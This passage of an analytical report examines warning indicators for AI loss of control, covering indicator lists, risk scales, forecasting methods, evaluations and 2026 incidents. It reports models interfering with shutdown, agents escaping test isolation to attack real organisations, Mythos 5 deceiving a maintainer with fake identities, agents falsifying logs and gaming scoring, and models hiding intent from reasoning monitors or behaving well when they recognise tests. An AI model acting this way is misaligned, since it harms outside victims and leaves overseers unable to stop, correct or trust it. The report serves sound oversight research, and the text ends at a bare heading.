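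Analysts can also watch the inputs to AI development, much as Japanese intelligence watched Soviet trains in 1945. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Companies can measure how much of their own AI research is done by AI. A system can't disguise these quantities by behaving well during a test, so tracking them partly answers Bostrom's argument.

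Inputs such as computing power are evidence of what AI systems can do, but not of their intent. Computing power would grow in much the same way whether the next generation of systems was safe or dangerous, so it has little diagnostic value on its own. It is more useful for deciding when to examine AI systems more closely. But it can mislead there too, because a better training method may produce a more capable system from the same chips.

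### The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators

In February 2026, three authors at the Institute for Security and Technology turned ideas like these into an indicator list. One of them, Steven Kelly, had worked for the FBI and on the US National Security Council staff. They relied mainly on four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with people from leading AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy institutes. They also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two tabletop exercises. The working group wanted to know whether warning shots had already occurred and how to recognise them.

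The list covers large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the agents developers build on them, but not AGI. All seven indicators are things an AI system might do.

| Indicator | Meaning | What a monitor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing unwanted goals in secret while seeming to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily a person can be influenced |
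| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what people allowed | Unusual network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training | Targets met by harmful or unintended means |
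| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe during use | Unrecorded changes to the model; slow decline in truthfulness |

Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. The Institute gives the example of a chatbot that developers train to earn high ratings from users. It learns to agree with users because they rate agreement highly, and it keeps doing so after release, even with someone who holds a dangerous misconception. The developers wanted a helpful system, but one that pleases people looked the same in training.

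The Institute describes eleven sets of findings, most from experiments, as indications that these behaviours are occurring. It states that all seven indicators have appeared, but Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, wrote on publication that "some of them" had. None of the eleven sets is labelled with the indicator "unauthorised resource acquisition". This may be a gap in the labelling, because the Institute's definition includes recruiting human help through manipulation, and in one test GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle by pretending to be visually impaired.

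Some of the findings have little diagnostic value. For example, about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code contained security flaws, and the Institute counts this as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers also write insecure code, and without knowing how often they do, nobody can tell whether the figure is evidence about an AI system's goals, let alone about a coming loss of control.

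### Where the list comes from

Grabo's three sources of indicators are logic, doctrine and a recent crisis, but only logic is available for AI catastrophe. Whatever its goals, an AI system will usually be better able to achieve them if it keeps running, keeps those goals and gains resources. An AI system that was escaping control would therefore probably resist shutdown, seek access and hide what it was doing.

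Nobody has a document that reveals an AI's plans the way a captured field manual reveals an army's. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but nobody can learn from these how a model would behave if it stopped following them. There has also been no real crisis to learn from. The Institute acknowledges that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could cause loss of control. For historical parallels, it uses accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, along with a thought experiment about how Soviet citizens lost control of their government.

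The authors filled the gap with expert opinion and with behaviour that researchers had already seen in AI models, so the indications they then found are weaker support for their list of indicators. If people see a model deceive someone, add deception to the list and then cite the same kind of behaviour as an indication, they haven't tested the list. One way to test it would be to keep the list unchanged from now on and see whether it can be used to predict which systems later cause trouble. The authors also don't estimate how often each behaviour occurs in systems that turn out to be harmless.

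The list has a serious gap on passive loss of control. Although the Institute expects a gradual loss of control, all seven indicators are forms of misbehaviour by an AI system. None would appear if a ministry handed over its decisions to AI that worked as intended. Warning of that would require indicators about people, such as how often officials overrule an AI recommendation or whether they could still do the work without AI.

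### Six levels and a deleted database

The Institute also proposes a colour-coded scale for the overall risk. In the criteria below, "production" means ordinary use outside laboratories and tests.

| Level | Name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 (green) | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (yellow) | Medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents |
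| 3 (orange) | High | Production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 (red) | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (black) | Emergency | Controls and corrections fail while harm occurs at scale; a system pursues misaligned goals with cascading effects |

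One of the Institute's own cases shows how hard the scale is to use. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. When questioned, it falsely said that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery.

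The Institute infers from the fake records and the false statement about recovery that the agent hid its mistake to stop people from intervening. That is plausible, but the agent may instead have produced the records because its task seemed to call for a full database, and the statement may have been a bad guess. The motive matters because an honest mistake is much weaker evidence of a coming loss of control than a cover-up.

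Even if we accept the Institute's reading, the case could fit any of three levels. It was an isolated production incident, which is Level 2. The Institute sees both deception and rudimentary self-preservation in it, which would meet one criterion for Level 3. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, two of the criteria for Level 4.

The Level 4 criteria are separated mostly by semicolons, with one "and/or" near the end, so it is unclear whether meeting any one of them is enough or all are required. If one is enough, this incident puts the world at the second-highest level of danger, although the Institute itself calls it isolated and quickly contained. If all are required, the incident falls well short, because a single incident is not widespread.

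The scale also depends on how much people use AI. Suppose that an agent causes a serious incident once in every million tasks, and people give agents a million tasks a month. If use grows a thousandfold while agents become ten times safer, incidents rise from one a month to 100, and the level goes up even though each task is safer. The higher count matters because more people are harmed, but it isn't evidence that the systems are becoming harder to control. Measuring incidents per task would distinguish growth in use from changes in safety.

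The authors decline to state the current level because they consider it outside the scope of their research. Their evidence puts it at Level 2 or above, since the report describes at least one production incident and several experiments that point to the same indicators. By Grabo's standard they have not yet warned anyone, because readers finish the report without knowing how worried the authors are. But publishing the criteria first gives others a chance to fix the ambiguities before a government relies on them.

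The Institute acknowledges other limits. Future systems may escape control in ways that nobody has listed. By Level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale, and they may act faster than people can respond. A decision-maker who waits for red may therefore have few options left.

### A stricter use of the term

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, has warned about loose use of the term "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that without a definition people can act on, officials may raise false alarms over lesser events. The public could then dismiss the whole danger as remote and speculative, and real early signs would be harder to recognise.

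To find out what researchers mean by the term, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They then proposed three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can stop it easily and cheaply.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
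- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is a 2011 US government threshold for a cyber attack serious enough to count as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded grade and four involved human extinction. Stix and colleagues would reserve the term "loss of control" for these two grades, and class the deleted database as a deviation.

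The same incident can therefore count as "severe" on one scale and fall below the lowest grade of loss of control on another. Apollo's grades reflect how much harm an event does, while several of the Institute's criteria concern what an event might reveal about worse ones to come. An incident that does little harm can still reveal a lot, as when a single soldier is caught carrying the invasion plan. Stix and colleagues allow for this by noting that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". Analysts would avoid much confusion if they reported harm and diagnostic value separately, for instance by describing the database case as a deviation with possible signs of concealment.

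Apollo's grades are meant to combine severity with persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm, but Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both, so their graph effectively has only one dimension. A dollar threshold also gives near misses a low grade. If a system copied itself to outside servers and engineers shut it down an hour later, the damage might be trivial, but few warning officers would want to give the incident the same grade as the deleted database.

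### Ranking indicators by how much they would change minds

Neither scale shows which signs deserve the most attention. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to measure this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. Each then named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened.

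The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could later settle with a clear yes or no. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change a forecast.

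There are several formulas for this, but a simple version shows the idea. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. An event has a 5% chance of happening by 2030 and would double that estimate to 2%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate slips to about 0.95%, since the two outcomes must average out at 1%. The expected change is:

(5% × 1 point) + (95% × 0.053 points) = about 0.1 points

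The most informative possible question would reveal whether extinction will happen. Its answer would move the forecast by 99 points with a probability of 1% and by 1 point with a probability of 99%, an expected change of 1.98 points. The expected change from the question about the 2030 event is therefore about 5% of this maximum.

A more dramatic event might raise the estimate from 1% to 50% but have only a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The expected change in the estimate is then about 0.01 percentage points, a tenth as much. By this measure, the best signs are reasonably likely to appear and would change the estimate a lot if they did.

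The five questions that the superforecasters found most informative are below, with the best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites for comparison. The percentages are shares of the maximum, averaged across forecasters.

| Question | Deadline | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or assets? | 2030 | 3.55% |
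| How much revenue does deep learning, the main technique in modern AI, bring in? | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million? | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Do pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible? | 2030 | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: does research on controlling superhuman AI succeed? | – | 0.28% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. For later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The websites had never tried to choose questions for this purpose, so the result shows that deliberate effort helps, but not that the interviews found the best possible indicators.

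The list covers topics that the Institute for Security and Technology's does not. The question about rights and assets would detect some forms of passive loss of control, since it concerns what happens to people rather than whether a system misbehaves. It is also much more precise than "multiple production incidents". For example, it would be met if AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question about pathogens is relevant to misuse, and the one about revenue is a rough measure of the resources going into AI.

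Superforecasters put more weight on signs of concrete harm, whereas experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, while nearly all the superforecasters were sceptical, so we can't tell from the study whether the difference came from the experts' expertise or from how worried each group already was. A sign that alarms AI researchers may therefore leave sceptical officials unmoved. An office that wants to persuade both groups should watch for signs that each has said in advance it would find convincing.

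Even the best question was expected to supply only about 6% of the maximum, partly because forecasters thought the event unlikely. This fits Yudkowsky's view that no single sign will settle the argument and Grace's view that evidence builds up. Several modest signs can add up to a large change if they are reasonably independent. But the top two questions may not be independent, because a society that lets AI systems take away people's rights may also respond badly when AI causes deaths.

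The numbers are not very reliable, because only eight people rated most questions, and they spent a minute or less on some estimates about very unlikely events decades away. The researchers finished collecting data in October 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. A high score also doesn't mean that a question matters for a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk passes 2%, an event that moves a forecast from 1% to 1.9% is informative but doesn't change the decision. A very unlikely sign may still be worth watching for if watching takes little effort and the sign would justify drastic action.

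The ratings also depend on people's predictions about their own reactions. Someone who expects to be alarmed by a particular event may find reasons not to be when it happens, as Yudkowsky would predict. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, opened four of the most informative questions to anyone in its *Conditional Trees* series (2024). When the first deadlines pass in 2030, the researchers can check whether forecasters changed their minds as much as they said they would.

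## Controlled tests of AI models as warning signs

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does, so evaluations can give warning analysts a measured rate for each sign. Grabo never had such rates, because nobody can rerun the summer of 1968 to see how often a Soviet build-up ends in an invasion. But to judge how well a sign distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, analysts would also need to know how often harmless models show it, and nobody has a collection of models already known to be harmless or dangerous.

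### Could it, and would it?

Researchers run two kinds of evaluation. Capability tests check whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, if someone told it to. Tests of conduct, often called alignment evaluations, give the model an opportunity to misbehave and check whether it does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers tests of conduct "a significantly harder scientific problem". Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

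For misuse, a capability test often gives analysts most of what they need, because a person supplies the intent. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A warning officer can treat this finding much like news that a weapon has gone on sale, and start looking for people who might try to use the model this way.

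Loss of control is harder, because analysts need to know what the model would do unprompted. Grabo could infer a government's intentions from a large military build-up because a build-up disrupts the country's own economy. Hacking skill involves no comparable disruption for an AI model. It comes from being trained to write and repair software, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

### The shutdown tests

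In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether models would accept being shut down. Each model worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7.

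Researchers disagreed about the cause. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was trying to finish the maths, which it treated as its main job. When they told the models that obeying the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model all stopped interfering.

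Palisade later tested more models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), and several still sometimes interfered with shutdown even when clearly instructed not to. How often they did so depended on the instruction's wording and placement. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

An analyst using the Institute for Security and Technology's list might have entered all 86 runs in which o3 interfered with its shutdown under "self-preservation". But 79 of them are weak evidence of that, because nobody had told o3 that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and a harmless model trained to finish its tasks might have done the same. The other 7 have more diagnostic value, because o3 had been told to allow the shutdown, and a model that reliably followed instructions would not have interfered.

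The clearer wording doesn't make the result reassuring. Someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency may not have written perfect instructions beforehand, and a system that keeps going only to finish its work is still hard to stop. The tests are better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of any wish to survive.

### A capability test that revealed conduct

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing seven models on hacking challenges in two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of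 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The code was never accepted, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. A general security alarm alerted the staff, who had no live monitoring designed for the test. They stopped every run within an hour.

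The staff set out to test the models' capabilities but also learned something about how they tend to behave. The behavior is harder to interpret because some challenges contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged rule-breaking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such flawed instructions. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

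The result came late as a warning, because Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June, though not in the configuration that UK AISI tested. The result still changed the company's assessment of its next model. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. These ratings have no numbers attached, so an outsider can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

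### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from there in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone and whether the rules allowed it.

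After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5 and two other models.

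An evaluator who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have judged it favorably, but its answers were a poor guide to its conduct, much as a government's peaceful statements are a poor guide to its troop movements. The model's written reasoning wasn't reliable either. Across the models, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often cited evidence that proved nothing. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all concluding that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. Their evidence about the cause is indirect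 because they lacked details of the training.

One-sided errors, which make a model's plans look better than they are, are a particular problem for warning because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may see nothing wrong. If the errors were random, some would make plans look worse than they were, and the monitor would eventually notice a problem. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

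### One hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated event, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
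|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
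| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly gave the rules or the possible harm as its reason for stopping, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore have gone further, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did score higher. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because models often gave several at once and their written reasoning may not reflect what produced their behaviour.

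A test of conduct is therefore also partly a test of capability. A weak model can look well behaved because it fails at everything, and its successor can look worse without any change in its tendencies. The true rate for Opus 4.8 could be higher than the reported figure, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached its limit on text length before the test was due to end.

### Models that recognise a test

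Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. They also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and the attack rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

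A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the results overstate or understate the danger. If it treats its surroundings as simulated, it may attack because it calculates that nobody will be hurt. If it recognises that researchers are checking its conduct, it may behave better than it would in real use.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model broke the rules of a simulated exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so newer models do not always do better. The result may overstate the risk, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It was still breaking the rules of the exercise, however.

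A model's claim that its situation isn't real can't fully excuse its conduct, because models sometimes make this claim when it is false. In July, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a "persona". OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal use of AI agents. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

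Researchers can look for test awareness inside a model as well as in what it writes. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the online writer cheema (2026), reviewers found this effect in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

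According to the critique, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This complaint is fair, since 43% could be alarming or trivial depending on the choices involved. Researchers could learn more by varying how convincing a scenario is and comparing the model's behaviour. If it attacked as rarely in the more convincing versions as in the others, better training would become the more likely explanation.

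### An indicator damaged by training

A developer can also damage an indicator by training against it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this experimentally in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by passing the tests without solving the problem. A second model flagged signs of cheating in the first model's written reasoning, and the researchers penalised the first model for them. The first model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning but continued to cheat.

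Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved more than it had. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

The experiment covered only coding tasks, so models may respond differently in other work. Military warning has a similar problem, because an army that learns which preparations its enemy watches for can hide those first. In an AI model, the visible sign may fade while the behaviour behind it continues if training penalises the sign more reliably than the behaviour. This can happen even if the model has no information that it is being monitored.

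A developer that finds bad conduct in a test will want to train it away, and may have to. But training a model against a test makes a good score on that test weaker evidence of good conduct. The developer therefore needs some tests that it never uses for training, just as a teacher needs exam questions that the students haven't practised.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving models are also weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

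### What a clean result is worth

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do the work. The lack of confirmed sabotage could mean that the models were safe, that they recognised the test, or that sabotage was too rare to appear.

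Rarity is the easiest of these to quantify. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 1% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce 10,000 attempts. Few real tasks are as likely to prompt an attempt as a hacking challenge the model has already failed several times, so the number in ordinary use would probably be much lower, but the test can't measure how much lower.

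Officials can use Bayes' rule to account for concealment when they interpret a test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would attack outsiders in real use. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one that does not recognise the test fails 80% of the time. If a dangerous model would never recognise the test, one pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 5%. But if it would recognise the test 90% of the time and then behave well, it would pass 92% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 19%.

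More tests may not help. If a dangerous model couldn't recognise tests and the results were independent, five passes would bring the chance that the model is dangerous below one in 10,000. But if there is a 90% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all five tests, because they use the same kind of simulation, five passes leave the chance that the model is dangerous at about 18%. An official who overlooked this shared flaw would be almost certain that the model was safe, based on very little evidence.

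The 100 simulated challenges share several features that could produce such a flaw. An automated process wrote the scenarios, and one model, Opus 5, ran the simulations and classified the results. If its simulations were unconvincing in some consistent way, the problem would affect all 100. The challenges were also all about hacking, so a model that behaved well in them might behave differently when managing a company's accounts.

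Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related weaknesses in its safety case. The company might be underestimating how strong its models' hidden capabilities are, or how often the models recognise tests. Either mistake would weaken several reassuring results at once.

Evaluators can learn more from a few tests with different weaknesses than from many with the same one. For example, they could combine a simulation with an examination of the model's internal activity and a review of its behaviour in real use. A model might recognise the simulation, and the tools for reading its internal activity might be unreliable, but these are separate problems. If all three gave a clean result, an analyst would have better grounds for multiplying the odds.

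### A floor under capability

Tests can still serve as warnings once models can recognise them. Although a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, success in a well-designed test sets a lower bound on what the model can do, because it can't fake an ability it lacks.

Failing a test does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on simulated networks. The model's results were still improving when it reached the test's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have improved them further. The model also failed a challenge built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

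Even the lower bound applies only to the conditions of the test. A simulated network may have no security staff, so a model that breaks into it might be caught quickly in a real company. The bound also doesn't indicate whether the model would use its ability without being asked.

Tests of conduct can also establish a minimum. After July 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that current models would never attack outsiders to finish a task, because one had tried to on the live internet. UK AISI could not say how likely this was elsewhere, but it didn't need to know that to take a simple precaution. It ended its standard practice of allowing open internet access in cyber tests.

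## Incidents and misuse outside the laboratory as warning signs

An incident on a real system is harder to dismiss than a result from a simulation, because the victim is real. But an incident becomes known only if somebody notices it and makes it public, whereas researchers record everything that happens in a test. When an AI agent exceeds its limits, most of the evidence is in the logs of the company running it. People who plan to misuse AI leave more traces that outsiders might notice.

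### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

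OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the episode back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 26 May one of them reached the internet through the store, and a month later some had administrator rights over the store. On 4 July their activity crashed it. Security staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed.

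By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Two days later they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and combined these with previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's servers.

The known harm is modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but the agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters by the time staff responded to an alarm on 19 July.

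OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine part of the episode. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers, but METR found that the agents had already worked out the answers. They mainly seemed to be looking for a way to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly expected to check how they had got each answer.

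Some agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind, so the logs analysts depend on may not be fully reliable. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and used AI to read most of the material. Their review did not cover the first message board or the takeover of OpenAI's cluster.

OpenAI had an indication about six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not know what the agents had been doing. OpenAI had no warning by Grabo's standard, because the evidence never reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

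### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. The details of its harm come from OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

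| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after it could neither reach its target nor end the task | Altered settings and read personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took login details, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
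| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In all four cases, an outside partner had built the exercise, and a setup mistake left the internet connection open, so these models could get online without breaking out, although their instructions stated that there was no connection. The OpenAI agents had found and exploited flaws to get online, so their case is stronger evidence of what agents can do against a deliberate barrier.

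The fourth incident happened in January, eight months before Anthropic disclosed it. The first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice, with help from its own AI-based defences, but an organisation with weaker security might never have known.

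Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the targets as part of a simulation, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the models continue, and that Anthropic should not have relied on it so heavily. Both companies had to correct their first accounts within about six weeks. A warning analyst should treat a company's first explanation as provisional and keep the original record so that it can be reexamined.

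### How serious a warning?

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last warning shot we get, though that is a guess.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the summer's incidents, including the July test by UK AISI, at Level 2 on the institute's six-level scale. The institute had declined to give a level in February. Its analysis could support a higher level, since it found three indicators in the UK case, which meets one of the criteria for Level 4. But an earlier *Q&A* (2026) on the scale explains that Level 4 begins when people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening. Staff stopped the runs they caught, so Level 4 seems too high.

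Level 3 is harder to rule out because it covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. The AI Incident Database has since recorded more cases involving OpenAI's agents. In one, an agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task.

The test conditions limit what the results show about ordinary use. The companies had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Many of the tasks were also impossible or nearly so. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

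Even so, the incidents have some diagnostic value. A model that reliably kept to its task would have stopped when the task proved impossible, and a few agents did refuse to join the attack after reading the message board. The Institute notes that earlier OpenAI models gave up at the same barrier. We would expect this order if weaker systems fail before stronger ones succeed, though nobody treated those failures as a warning at the time.

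### Collecting incidents from public reports

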